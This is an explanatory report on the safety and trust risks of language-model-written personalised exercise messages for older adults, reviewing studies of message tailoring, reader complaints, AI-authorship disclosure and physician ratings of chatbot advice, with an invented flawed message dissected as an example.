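# Safety and trust risks of personalised AI health messages for older adults

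## How a health message is tailored, and three ways it can go wrong

A tailored health message is a short text that encourages one person to do something for their health and is adapted to facts about them, such as their routines, preferences, illnesses or recent activity. Researchers first sent these messages as printed letters and later through websites and phones. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write new text in reply to instructions, can now write a new message for every reader every day. Many of those readers are older adults (aged 65 or over), who often have several illnesses at once and can fall if they follow bad advice about exercise.

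Physical activity is a common subject of these messages. It lowers the risk of chronic disease and improves balance. *An eHealth Intervention to Promote Physical Activity and Social Network* (Boekhout, Peels and colleagues, 2017) reports that 55% of older adults in the Western world fall short of the recommended level of activity, compared with 19% of younger adults.

Research on health-behaviour change studies why people who know that walking is healthy still don't walk, and what would help. Confidence, habit, pain, company and the state of the pavement all matter. According to Self-Determination Theory, an influential account, people keep up a behaviour when they have a choice about it (autonomy), feel able to do it (competence) and have other people's support (relatedness). Tailoring also relies on the expectation that readers pay more attention to a text that seems to be about them.

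Researchers define "tailoring" and "personalisation" in different ways. Ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation from published work and interviews with ten researchers. They suggest keeping "tailoring" for if-then rules that match content to the traits of a group, and "personalisation" for inserting someone's own details, such as a name, or drawing inferences about that person. In its broad sense, tailoring covers both. The distinction is still useful because most of the problems start with inferences about an individual.

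### Rules and a library of messages

Active Plus, a Dutch programme that Boekhout's team adapted for single people over 65 with chronic illness, uses the older method of tailoring. Participants fill in a questionnaire. A computer program then applies if-then rules to their answers to select passages that people wrote in advance, and joins these into a letter of advice. Someone with arthritis, for instance, gets a suggestion to join a local swimming club for people with the same impairment.

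While writing the library, Boekhout and colleagues found that little general advice holds for everybody. They sent a questionnaire to 35 physiotherapists, and the ten who replied disagreed widely about which activities to recommend for each disease. All ten explained that standard advice cannot suffice because complaints vary so much within a single disease. They added that many patients have more than one disease, that an activity that helps one may harm another, and that poor eyesight or balance may be a bigger obstacle than the disease itself. The team therefore made the letters more cautious and told participants to ask a physiotherapist or family doctor when in doubt. Once in the library, this advice goes to every participant whose answers trigger its rule.

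A carefully worded message may still not change behaviour. Volders, Bolman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Active Plus, a Computer-Tailored Physical Activity Intervention*, compared 260 chronically ill people aged 65 and over who received the tailored letters with 325 on a waiting list. They found no effect on activity measured by a motion sensor, and only some gains in self-reported activities such as cycling.

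### Nine texts for nine kinds of day

A smaller, more recent message library shows the whole method clearly. In *Content Validation and Perceived Value of Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity*, Adeyemi, Chippendale and colleagues (2026) drew on Self-Determination Theory to write nine texts of at most 160 characters. Each text is matched to one pattern in the data from a step-counting watch.

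| What the watch recorded | Gist of the text |
|---|---|
| Goal exceeded (for example, 6,000 steps or more) | Praise for an extra active day |
| Goal met (for example, 5,000 steps) | Well done; every step makes a difference |
| About 4,000 to 4,999 steps | So close; a few more steps next time |
| Fewer than 4,000 steps | Everyone has slower days; try a short walk or move around the house |
| No data | No worries; remember to wear the watch |
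| More activity than the day before | Good news; small changes add up |
| Less activity than the day before | That's okay; a little movement can help |
| Three or more active days in a row | Praise for commitment |
| Three or more inactive days in a row | An offer to set a small goal, such as a five-minute stretch |

These texts are bland, which helps keep them accurate. The system sends "you moved more yesterday than the day before" only when the step data show it, so the data that trigger the message also support its claim. The health claims are also modest, stating that movement "can help boost your mood and health" without specifying how much or by when.

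Fourteen experts judged whether each text was relevant and clear. Between 86% and 100% of them rated each text relevant, with the two lowest scores for the texts about missing data and about a run of inactive days. Then 310 older adults (average age 70.1) and 305 care partners (relatives or friends who give an older person unpaid support) rated how motivating each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. All nine texts got a median of 4 from both groups. That score is good but not very informative, because warm praise got the same median as a reminder to put on a watch. Two-thirds of the older adults described their health as excellent, which may have pushed the ratings up. Adeyemi and colleagues collected opinions about the texts but did not measure whether anyone walked further.

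The paper does sketch a possible, more personal version. The first text in the table would greet a woman called Maria by name and tell her "you exceeded your 5000-step goal even on a rainy day". Nobody in the study rated this version, so it is unknown whether it works better than the plain one.

The plain text needs only a step count, but Maria's tailored message also needs her name, her goal and the weather where she was, and each of these can be wrong. Mentioning the rain also implies that Maria braved bad weather to get her steps in, when she may have walked round a shopping centre. According to the study's discussion, such details must be accurate and respect what the participant wants, or they risk being demotivating and clichéd.

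### From the person to the prompt to the text

A system that uses a language model replaces the library with a prompt, the set of instructions and personal details that the model receives before it writes. *Creating Opportunities* (Choudhry, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a prototype activity coach for older people, in enough detail to follow the steps.

The system first builds a profile of the user with basic personal data, goals and health problems. In the test version, the profile also included step counts and past conversations. Administrators write a set of instructions, called the persona, which sets the tone (empathetic, simple) and some general rules, such as advising a user who reports pain to stop exercising. When the user asks something, the software searches a collection of exercise guidelines and safety advice for relevant passages. It then uses a template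 to combine the profile, persona and passages into one prompt, which the model uses to write its reply.

Four people aged 60 to 70 tried the prototype with the team, using a made-up user's profile. They disliked the idea of filling in long forms at the start and preferred the coach to learn about them gradually, for example by asking how tired they were after a workout. This is reasonable, but it means the model has to write personal-sounding messages from a nearly empty profile in the first weeks.

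Other systems use different inputs. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, a 30-day study of adults generally, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model GPT-4 Turbo each participant's answers about that day's confidence and social influences, and a few lines in the participant's own words. One version also included the previous ten days of interactions, including the model's own messages. This gives continuity, but it may also lead the model to repeat its mistakes, because a detail it makes up one day is part of the next day's prompt.

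Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for promoting physical activity* that earlier conversational programs often dissatisfied users because they followed rigid scripts. A language model can respond to whatever the person just wrote. But it produces text by continuing the prompt with likely words, and nothing in that process checks each clause against the record unless a developer adds such a step. The store of guidelines in the Choudhry prototype can reduce false claims about exercise, but it contains no information about what a particular woman did the previous afternoon.

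Model-written messages are also harder for people to review. Fourteen experts can read nine texts, but with model-written messages, researchers may have to rely on a sample. Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected opinions on such a sample from 630 adults aged 40 and over in *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*. The message a person receives may still be one that nobody has read before.

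### An invented message for an invented reader

Three faults matter most here. An overstated benefit is a claim that an action will do more, or work sooner or more surely, than the evidence supports. An assumed feeling is a claim that the recipient feels something they did not report and may not feel. An assumed activity is a claim that the recipient did or does something the available data do not show.

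The following example is invented, the reader as well as the message. Ruth is 74. Her profile lists knee pain, a liking for gardening and a cup of tea at ten every morning. A tracker on her hip recorded 2,900 steps yesterday and a stretch of light movement in the afternoon. The prompt asks for a warm, motivating message, and the model produces this (the labels in brackets are not part of the text):

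> Good morning, Ruth! You must be so proud (*assumed feeling*) of your hour in the garden yesterday (*assumed activity*). Before your ten o'clock tea, stand up from your chair ten times. Do it every day and your knee pain will be gone in two weeks (*overstated benefit*).

Some of the message is fine. Ruth did report her tea habit, and tying a new exercise to it is sensible. But "I hope you enjoyed your tea this morning" would be unjustified, because she may not have had tea today.

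The most dangerous part of the message is the promise that her knee pain will be gone in two weeks, which overstates the size, speed and certainty of the benefit. Cochrane's *Is exercise an effective therapy to treat knee osteoarthritis?* (December 2024) reviewed 139 trials with 12,468 people. On a 100-point scale, exercise improved pain by 8.7 points compared with a placebo or extra attention, and by 13.1 points compared with no treatment, usual care or limited education. Confidence in both figures was low. The review treats 12 points as the smallest change that makes a real difference to a patient, so the average benefit is close to that threshold. *Effectiveness of exercise therapy for osteoarthritis* (Schleimer, Teichert and colleagues, search to November 2025) found small short-term effects on knee pain of similar size, but rated the certainty as very low and noted that larger or longer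 trials showed less benefit.

Even a modest sentence, such as "exercise may ease the pain of knee osteoarthritis a little", would need a diagnosis that the prompt did not contain. Osteoarthritis is only one possible cause of "knee pain". The prompt also included nothing about Ruth's balance, her other illnesses or what her doctor has told her, the same factors that led the Dutch physiotherapists to distrust standard advice. The Cochrane review found, with low certainty, that exercise may cause more adverse events than no treatment does.

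If Ruth believes the message, she might push on through pain that she should see a doctor about, or put off the appointment until the two weeks are up. If she follows the advice and her knee still hurts, she may decide that exercise doesn't work, or that she did it wrong, and give up something that could have helped a bit. If she has had a bad knee for ten years, she will probably laugh at the message and trust the next one less, even if it is accurate. The sender will have lost credibility, which means how far a person believes a message and its sender.

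Readers may not always see through false promises. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, participants rated true texts as more credible than false ones in every format, but they found false texts more credible when these appeared as a conversation with a language model than when the same words appeared as an online article. The study did not set out to test older readers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to Ruth.

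The hour in the garden is a different sort of error. Ruth's profile listed gardening and her tracker recorded movement, so the model inferred that she had been gardening. She may have spent the afternoon clearing out a cupboard. Volders and colleagues point out that motion sensor data do not show which activity a person was doing, and that a single device cannot even distinguish sitting from standing. Some sensors also miss movements that are common in gardening and housework, depending on where people wear them.

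The system can also mistake an active day for a slow one, and the human-written library is no safer against this error. If Ruth really had spent two hours kneeling among the beans, her 2,900 steps would still have triggered the text about slower days. Being told she had a lazy afternoon while her back was still stiff from weeding would probably lower her opinion of the sender.

Ruth knows what she did yesterday, so an assumed activity is the easiest of the three faults for her to catch. This limits the harm as long as she is the only reader. A daughter or nurse who gets a report about Ruth's day can't check it against memory. In one case, a model's summary of home-sensor data included a nap that never happened.

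The message also tells Ruth that she must be proud, although the prompt contained no report of her mood. The model probably wrote this because encouraging prose often describes people feeling proud after exercise. If Ruth gave up after ten minutes because of her knee and was miserable about it, the message congratulates her on a bad day. The wording "you must be" makes this worse because it leaves her no room to disagree. The line is more likely to irritate her and make the messages less credible than to cause injury, but a person in low spirits could reasonably conclude that the sender pays no attention, and stop mentioning how she feels.

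A repaired message, also invented, might read: "Good morning, Ruth. If your knee allows it, you could try standing up slowly from a firm chair a few times before your tea. Stop if it hurts, and ask your doctor or physiotherapist which exercises suit your knee." Every personal detail in it comes from Ruth's profile. It is less cheerful than the first version, and a designer who measures only how motivating people find a text might well pick the first.

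### What twenty older people wanted from an app

It is unclear whether older people want cheerfulness in the first place. Choudhry, Mshvelidze and colleagues interviewed 20 people aged 65 and over in the United States for *Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps* (2026). The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between May 2024 and January 2025.

Most of the older adults wanted to maintain their abilities and saw no need to keep improving. They hoped to stay independent, keep their minds clear and be able to play with a grandchild on the floor. As one woman put it, "I'm not training for a marathon." Others had different goals, including a man who trained six days a week for bodybuilding competitions. But for most, a message that always asks for a few more steps starts from the wrong goal, even if everything it says is true.

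Opinions on gamification, such as points, badges and streaks, were split. Fourteen participants liked it and seven said it did not motivate them. Those counts add up to more than the number of participants, so at least one person must have said both. That is plausible, since one man complained "I don't need a pat on the back" but admitted to walking round his kitchen island to close the activity rings on his watch. Others called such features childish or unsuited to people their age, and one woman had friends who fretted whenever they missed 10,000 steps. Another woman objected to a device that told her to breathe. None of these people was reacting to a message that assumed a feeling, as Ruth's did, but their annoyance at unrequested praise and instructions suggests that such a message might also annoy people.

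Fourteen of the 20 participants were willing to try an AI coach. Choudhry and colleagues grouped all 20 by the role they wanted AI to play. Nine saw it as a tool that answers when asked, eight as a coach that gives direction and holds them to a plan, and three as a companion. The same message could therefore please one reader and annoy another. One woman wanted a coach blunt enough to tell her she was slacking, while one man preferred encouragement to scolding.

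Eleven participants strongly wanted personalisation. One asked for advice that took account of her schedule and the weather, which is close to what Maria's text offers. But five had very strong worries about privacy, and many doubted that AI would be accurate. It is hard to satisfy all these wishes at once because a system with less data about a person has to guess more or write more generally.

The 20 participants were a narrow sample. All were white and had university degrees, and most lived in one urban area of the Midwest and were fairly comfortable financially. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists, flyers and the newsletter of a lifelong-learning institute. By contrast, about half of the 310 older adults who rated the nine texts were not white, and 83% had no education beyond high school. People with less education or less technical confidence might trust an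 AI coach more than the 20 participants did, or might not want one at all. The participants also had not used the coach they were describing. The researchers showed them pictures of possible avatars and asked them to imagine the rest.

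## AI-written exercise texts judged by 630 adults aged 40 and over

Tabaczynski and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Penn State University, asked 630 adults to read 80 texts about physical activity that ChatGPT had written and to pick out the bad ones. The readers flagged about one text in twenty as culturally insensitive and slightly more for poor quality. These results are mostly encouraging for health programmes that want to text thousands of people. But the texts had been checked extensively before the readers rated them, and the number of complaints varied with what readers knew about who had written them.

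The participants were 40 or older, with an average age of 56.8 (standard deviation 10.1). If their ages followed a bell curve, only about one in five was 65 or over, so this is mainly evidence about middle-aged people. They were recruited across the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People who regularly use such a site are probably at ease with short texts on a screen, and an 85-year-old who is new to smartphones may react differently.

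### Eighteen rounds before the first reader

Besides collecting complaints, the survey was meant to identify which features of a prompt help ChatGPT write texts that make people want to move, according to the University of Michigan project page *Optimizing prompts for text messages to evoke urges for physical activity*. The page lists 640 participants, ten more than Tabaczynski and colleagues included in their analysis of complaints.

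The team used a factorial design, in which researchers combine several prompt features in different ways and collect the resulting texts. Each text then counts towards the estimates for several features at once. Every participant read texts from different kinds of prompt, so someone who rates everything harshly lowers the scores on both sides of each comparison.

Two of the prompts' features matter for the complaints. Some prompts asked for texts about moving more, and others about sitting less. Some asked for a description of the activity itself, and others of getting ready for it. The table illustrates these differences with invented texts.

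| | Doing it | Preparing for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Move more** | Take a ten-minute walk after lunch. | Put your walking shoes by the door tonight. |
| **Sit less** | Stand up during the next advert break. | Leave the remote control across the room so you have to get up for it. |

The team needed about 18 rounds of internal review to get usable texts, according to the university's news report, *A pocket-sized personal trainer*. In these rounds, they changed the prompts and checked the output, aiming for texts that were varied, evidence-based and suitable for the audience.

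The complaint rates therefore apply to texts produced after exercise researchers had spent a long time working on the prompts. Some of the benefit of that work lasts, because a good prompt keeps producing better texts. But a programme that writes a prompt in an afternoon and sends out the texts unchecked should expect more complaints, though how many more is unknown.

The review also checked whether the texts overstated the benefits of exercise, which participants could not easily judge. A reader can tell at once that a text is patronising or doesn't fit her life, but she is much less able to tell whether ten minutes of walking will lower her blood pressure by the amount stated. Every participant could miss an overstated benefit, so the low complaint rates are weak evidence that the stated benefits were accurate.

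### Five texts in eighty

Each of the 630 participants sorted the 80 texts twice, once for cultural sensitivity and once for quality. Out of a possible 50,400 judgements of each kind, they made 49,859 on cultural sensitivity and 49,894 on quality. About 2,440 of the sensitivity judgements (4.9%) and 3,040 of the quality judgements (6.1%) were flags. Because a participant could flag the same text on both counts, the share of judgements with at least one flag must be between 6% and 11%.

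For the average reader, 6.1% means about five texts in 80 with a quality problem. At that rate, someone who received one text a day would get a problem text about every 16 days on average. The gaps would vary. If each day's text had an independent 6.1% chance of a problem, a little over a third of 16-day stretches would contain none, and others would contain two or three. At four texts a day, the average gap would be about four days.

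Participants also varied widely around this average. To analyse the number of flags per participant, Tabaczynski and colleagues used a zero-inflated model, which is designed for counts with more zeros than an ordinary statistical model would predict. This suggests that many participants flagged nothing. If, hypothetically, half of them had no complaints about quality, the other half would have flagged about ten texts each, or one every eight days.

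Some people are fussier than others, but the content of the texts also matters. A woman who has never danced will object to every text about dancing, so if the model often suggests dancing, she will be annoyed repeatedly while her neighbour is happy. The sender could fix this by asking her a single question.

It is also hard to know whether 6.1% is a good rate. The model wrote all 80 texts, so the survey has no comparable rate for texts written by people, who also make unsuitable suggestions, such as dancing for someone who doesn't dance. The survey setting could have raised or lowered the rate. The researchers asked participants to look for faults, which people don't usually do when they read a text in daily life, but paid participants hurrying through 80 texts may have missed some bad ones.

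### "I don't dance"

According to the University of Michigan, complaints about quality were usually about relevance and rarely about open offensiveness. A text suggesting dancing drew the reply "I don't dance", and one that recommended standing up for the morning coffee drew "I don't drink coffee". Participants also flagged texts that might not suit people from other cultures, so some flags were guesses about how others would feel.

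The two similar replies point to slightly different faults. The suggestion to dance is a bad idea for this person, but it makes no claim about her and she can ignore it. A text that tells someone to stand during "your morning coffee" assumes that the reader drinks coffee in the morning. That is an assumed activity, like the invented hour in Ruth's garden, except that here the model had no profile or tracker to misread. It wrote for an average American, and many Americans drink coffee in the morning.

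This may help to explain why texts about sitting less received more quality flags than texts about moving more. "Go for a walk" works at any time of day and requires few facts about the reader. Advice on sitting less usually has to mention an occasion when people sit, such as breakfast, a favourite programme or a phone call, and it may get the reader's routine wrong. Tone may also play a part, because many people accept that they ought to exercise, but being told how to drink their coffee can feel like nagging.

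Tabaczynski and colleagues found that texts about preparing for activity drew more quality flags than texts about doing it. The reasons are a matter of conjecture. Preparation texts may have drawn more flags because they make assumptions, for example that the reader owns walking shoes or already plans to go out tomorrow. A reader without such plans may find the text pointless, and one who has exercised for forty years may find it condescending.

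A Swedish study offers some support for the conjecture. *Older adults as designers of behavior change strategies to increase physical activity* (Janols, Sandlund and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops in which nine people aged 71 to 87 discussed messages for an exercise app. One message began "You need to plan" and told readers to settle the time and place of their exercises. A few participants liked its directness, but others were very annoyed that a stranger was telling them what they needed. Another message said that, according to research, people are more likely to exercise if they put it in their weekly schedule. Some participants liked this message because they believed it. Both messages recommend planning ahead, so the subject alone did not cause the annoyance.

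Dropping the unpopular subjects in response to the flags would be a mistake. Janols and colleagues cite a figure of 9.4 sedentary waking hours a day for older people living independently. A programme that recommended only walks would get fewer complaints but would not address those hours. Asking people when they usually sit, and what they do while sitting, seems a better remedy.

### What changed when readers knew

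Tabaczynski and colleagues told half of the participants beforehand that AI had written the texts. According to their abstract, these participants flagged more texts as culturally insensitive, as did participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI. The abstract does not link either factor to the quality flags or give the size of the differences.

The university's report describes the result differently, saying that among people who knew about the AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI flagged more texts as possibly insensitive. The two versions can both be true, but they don't show what happened in the other half of the sample. People who like AI may flag more texts regardless of who they think wrote them, or they may do so only when they know AI wrote them.

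Tabaczynski at first found the result "a little counterintuitive", since one might expect people who like AI to judge it leniently. She suggests that people with a positive attitude may also know more about AI, including the biases in its training data and output, and so know what to look for.

This explanation is most convincing if attitudes to AI are linked to flagging only among the participants who knew that AI wrote the texts. Readers who think a health worker wrote a text have no reason to apply their knowledge of chatbots to it, though some in the other half may have guessed. If AI enthusiasts also flagged more texts without knowing the author, there must be another explanation.

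The participants who liked AI more may have been more conscientious and thought harder about each text. But conscientious readers should also find more quality problems, and the abstract links attitudes only to cultural insensitivity. Education or age could also explain the link. Younger or more educated people may both like AI more and notice insensitivity to other cultures more readily, which would connect attitudes with flags even if nobody in the survey knew anything about training data. This would not explain why telling people about the AI made a difference, provided the researchers chose at random whom to tell.

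Suggestion is another possible explanation. Newspapers have reported on biased AI for years, so telling readers that AI wrote a text and then asking whether it is culturally insensitive comes close to telling them what to find. This fits the pattern well, because it would raise the number of flags for insensitivity but not for quality. It is also compatible with Tabaczynski's explanation, since people who follow AI closely have probably read more of those reports.

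The two explanations differ on whether the extra flags were right. Knowledgeable readers would be catching real problems that others had missed, whereas suspicious readers would be seeing problems in harmless texts. An experiment could test this by mixing texts with known faults in with good ones. If disclosure helps people find faults, they should flag more of the faulty texts but no more of the good ones. If it only makes them wary, they should flag more of both. A separate quiz about AI would also show whether knowing about AI matters more than liking it.

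A national poll provides slight evidence against the knowledge explanation. Gavin's *Older adults and AI* reports the poll, which surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 in February 2025. People who had used AI were more likely to express some trust in what it produces, so familiarity did not obviously go with more fault-finding. But someone can trust AI in general and still know where it tends to make mistakes. On the present evidence, a mixture of knowledge and suggestion seems the most likely explanation.

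Participants sorted the texts by insensitivity and quality, and those who were most positive about AI complained more. These results do not show that most older people distrust AI texts. The trade organisation ICAA summarised the study under the headline *Some older adults don't trust AI texts to boost physical activity* (2026), which goes further than the results.

The extra complaints would also be a poor reason to conceal that AI wrote the texts. Apart from any legal duty to disclose this, 92% of people in the poll Gavin describes wanted to know when information was AI-generated. Half were not confident they could spot AI-generated information that was wrong. People in fair or poor health were more likely to lack this confidence, and bad exercise advice is most dangerous for them.

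### The same text under another name

Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, isolated the effect of a source label by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated source. Their participants were 480 American smokers, about a fifth of them 55 or older. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote all the messages, but some participants read that the campaign came from smoking experts and creative writers, and others that it came from artificial intelligence.

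Participants gave the experts a credibility score of 5.85 out of 7 and the AI 5.49. The label did not significantly change how effective they found the message or how strongly they intended to quit. Chang and colleagues take this as some reassurance that disclosure won't undermine a campaign. The finding about intentions is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the anti-smoking messages did not raise intentions to quit above those of a comparison group that read about how tobacco grows, so there was no apparent effect for the label to weaken.

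Disclosure also had a mild effect on younger readers. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) showed 142 people aged 18 to 24 a mixture of anti-vaping tweets and messages from Bloom, an older language model. Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 out of 5 and the tweets 4.18. With accurate labels, they scored 4.23 and 4.21. Disclosure almost closed the gap, but it did not significantly change how people ranked the messages. In a second study, disclosure made people with moderately negative attitudes towards AI less likely to prefer AI messages. This is closer to the expected result than the Michigan finding, although choosing a favourite message is a different task from flagging an insensitive one.

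Learning afterwards how a message was produced can also change a reader's preferences. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) asked nine participants in a month-long study, mostly of students, to rank ten messages they had received. The researchers then explained which came from fixed templates and which from a language model, and asked for a new ranking. Some preferences shifted, even though the wording had not changed. Nine interviews from a sample with an average age under 22 can't show how common this would be among older adults.

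Other experiments suggest that a label matters less than the text it accompanies. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. They found intuitive advice more credible, especially when the stakes were high.

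That last finding is worrying when a text overstates benefits. A promise that gentle stretching will cure a stiff back sounds intuitive, so a reader may accept it despite the AI label. Advice to keep a sore knee moving may be better founded but still sound wrong to her. Knowing that AI wrote a text doesn't help people much in judging whether it is true.

These studies also can't show how readers respond to labels on bad texts, because researchers are reluctant to give people false health advice. Chang and colleagues checked their messages for errors before using them. In the German experiment *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a nutritional scientist screened every text, and the researchers warn that labels might affect trust more when a text is poor.

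Older people disagree about whether the author matters. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older participants discussed health videos with human or computer-generated presenters. Before watching, most of one group cared only about whether the content was useful and matched their experience. Another group was hostile, and one member said, "Even real people lie, let alone AI." While watching, participants could not reliably tell the two kinds of presenter apart, and they relied on what they already knew about health. This is sensible, but it helps only with subjects they know something about.

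### "Lazy bones" from a friend or a stranger

A motivational message can charm or offend depending on who sent it, as Janols and colleagues found in workshops in Sweden. As homework, each participant wrote messages they would like to hear after doing their exercises and after skipping them. The groups then ranked and discussed these messages.

One message read "Get up and get to it, lazy bones!" Some participants loved it and others found it offensive. One said it might be all right from a friend, because "you need to hear the tone". A woman thought a physiotherapist could say it to a patient she knew well. The participants agreed that it was easy to misread when it came from an unknown sender.

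A gentler message, which began "We've seen that you haven't worked out in a while" and then suggested some new exercises, went wrong for a different reason. One participant objected to the "we" and said that Big Brother was watching. The complaint was about being watched by someone unidentified. This irritation arose with messages about missed exercise. Participants often appreciated messages about exercise they had done, although sending these requires just as much monitoring.

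A few of the nine participants said the sender made no difference to them, which is enough to rule out a general claim about how older readers respond to the sender. All nine already walked or exercised regularly.

In the Michigan survey, Tabaczynski's team told people who had written the texts, while participants in the Swedish workshops wanted to know who was sending them. The author and the sender can differ, as when a physiotherapist sends her patients a text that AI wrote and she approved. Patients may then care more about her name on the text than about the software, or they may feel cheated when they find out that AI wrote it. Neither study tested this combination, although many clinics would probably use AI-written texts this way.

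Janols and colleagues responded to the workshops by designing a virtual physiotherapist whose personality users can set to enthusiastic, information-oriented or interested. This gives the messages a consistent voice and lets users avoid one that irritates them. The design is less likely to meet the wish for a transparent sender, because a virtual physiotherapist is not someone the reader can know.

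### From wanting to move to moving

The Michigan team has continued to study what makes a text effective. In the survey of 640 people, participants also rated how strongly they wanted to move after reading each text. The project page lists the paper on these urges as under review, but the page may be out of date. It also lists the paper on complaints as under review, and that paper has since appeared in *The Journals of Gerontology*.

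A second survey tested whether the best prompts from the first were really better. According to the University of Michigan's *Validating optimized prompts for text messages to elicit urges for physical activity*, 298 inactive adults aged 40 and over compared texts from generic prompts with texts from the combinations of features that had produced the strongest and weakest urges. Repeating the comparison with new people is a good precaution, because when many combinations are tested, the top result is often partly due to luck. When the team last updated the page, it had finished the analysis and was preparing a paper.

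Selecting prompts by the urges they produce may unintentionally favour those that lead the model to exaggerate. A text that promises more energy by Friday may well create a stronger urge than one that promises a small benefit over several months. The team could catch such exaggeration in its review for evidence if it checks the winning texts as carefully as the first 80.

In the third study, *Optimizing personalization to enhance perceived relevance of text message content*, the University of Michigan plans to have 635 adults aged 40 and over describe their activity preferences, interests, daily routines and the places where they can be active. The model then writes texts for each person, using these details to varying degrees. Participants read 96 texts and rate how relevant each one is to them. Data collection was under way in mid-2026.

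This design should show which kinds of personal detail are worth asking for, which is more useful than knowing only whether personalised texts beat generic ones overall. If daily routine matters a great deal and interests hardly at all, for example, a programme could ask fewer questions and store less private information. However, people will rate the texts soon after describing themselves, so the ratings may overstate how relevant the texts would seem later, when a text might mention a morning swim at a pool that has since closed.

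All three studies measure what people think or feel after reading, but a further trial will count steps. According to its registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the trial will involve 150 adults aged 40 and over who do less than 90 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week. They will be randomly assigned to receive either texts from earlier studies or newly created ones, up to four a day for three months. The texts will arrive at random times in the first month, then at times based on each person's earlier responses. A thigh sensor will record steps for a week before the texts start, after three months and again after six.

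The registration does not state that AI wrote the new texts, but this seems likely because a grant summary on Find Trial's page *Helping older adults stick with exercise and protect thinking skills* mentions a comparison between AI-generated and human-written messages at the same centre. The team expects the last measurements in August 2027. People with dementia, signs of mild cognitive impairment or trouble walking unaided cannot take part, so the step counts will come from adults healthier than many of the people a public programme would text.

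## Exercise messages from three chatbots checked against expert advice

Most readers can't check the health claims in an exercise message, so specialists have to. In *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* (Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues, 2026), a geriatrician and a sports medicine physician scored messages from three chatbots against an international consensus on exercise in old age. The scores were high, and both physicians gave every message full marks for containing nothing made up. But the study is weak evidence about overstated benefits, because the physicians didn't score exaggeration separately.

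### Thirty-nine messages

The team, from two hospitals in Burkina Faso, used ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 15 July 2025. All three versions are now out of date. Each model wrote one English message for each of 13 conditions, including arthritis, heart failure, dementia, osteoporosis and type 2 diabetes. The team started a new conversation for each message so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

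The prompt asked for at most 150 words in simple language for a person aged 65 or over, "focusing on prevention". The message had to cover what to consider when prescribing exercise, how the disease may progress and why exercise matters, and which types of exercise to do. It also had to end with a motivating sentence. The prompt did not include the consensus, so the models had to rely on their training.

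The consensus comes from the International Conference on Frailty and Sarcopenia Research (ICFSR). Sarcopenia is the loss of muscle with age. *International Exercise Recommendations in Older Adults (ICFSR)* (Izquierdo, Merchant and colleagues, 2021) lists how exercise might help with each of the 13 conditions, what to watch out for and which exercise to choose. For example, people with narrowed leg arteries should exercise only until the leg pain starts, then rest and repeat. Bauman (2025), in *Commentary on Izquierdo (2024)*, notes that an update has since appeared. Bayala and colleagues date their standard to 2021 but give it the title of the update, so it is unclear which edition the physicians used.

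The physicians scored each message from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without knowing which model had written it. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the consensus, and "relevance" meant how well the message might encourage an older person to exercise. The table gives the geriatrician's average first and the sports physician's second.

| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.15 / 4.00 | 4.62 / 4.54 | 3.31 / 3.31 |
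| Clarity | 5.00 / 5.00 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 4.92 / 5.00 |
| Safety | 4.46 / 4.23 | 4.85 / 4.77 | 4.23 / 4.15 |
| Relevance | 4.15 / 4.15 | 4.69 / 4.69 | 3.31 / 3.38 |
| Absence of fabrication | 5.00 / 5.00 | 5.00 / 5.00 | 5.00 / 5.00 |
| Overall | 4.55 / 4.48 | 4.63 / 4.60 | 4.15 / 4.17 |

Claude and ChatGPT both did significantly better than DeepSeek, but the difference between Claude and ChatGPT was small enough to be due to chance. Bayala and colleagues suggest that Claude was more accurate partly because it can process more text at once, which would help it follow the guideline. This seems unlikely because the prompt contained no guideline.

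DeepSeek's messages scored only 3.31 for accuracy but a perfect 5 for absence of fabrication, so they were probably vague or incomplete, with little that was plainly false. The two physicians' agreement was 0.668, where 1 is perfect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -0.074 to 0.790, so their agreement may have been little better than chance.

### Safety, dose and reading level

Claude had the best average score for safety but also wrote the message with the lowest score. The geriatrician's average and spread for Claude fit only one set of whole-number scores, twelve 5s and one 3. The same arithmetic shows that the geriatrician gave ChatGPT and DeepSeek nothing below 4. The sports physician also gave one of Claude's messages a 3. A patient whose condition was covered by the weak message would get no benefit from the twelve good ones. The article gives no examples of the advice or omissions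 behind the lower scores.

The study hardly tested advice on how much to exercise or how hard. Izquierdo and colleagues recommend strength training two or three days a week, 20 to 60 minutes of aerobic exercise on three to seven days, and balance training on one to seven days. But the physicians used a separate part of the recommendations, the advice for each disease, and the prompt asked only for types of exercise. A message could probably have scored 5 for accuracy without saying how often to exercise.

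This matters because a benefit may depend on the dose. In one trial described in the consensus, symptoms fell by half in 61% of people with major depression who did high-intensity strength training, compared with 29% of those who did low-intensity training and 21% of those who received usual care from a family doctor. A message that a few lifts with light weights will relieve depression would wrongly attribute the results of high-intensity training to light exercise.

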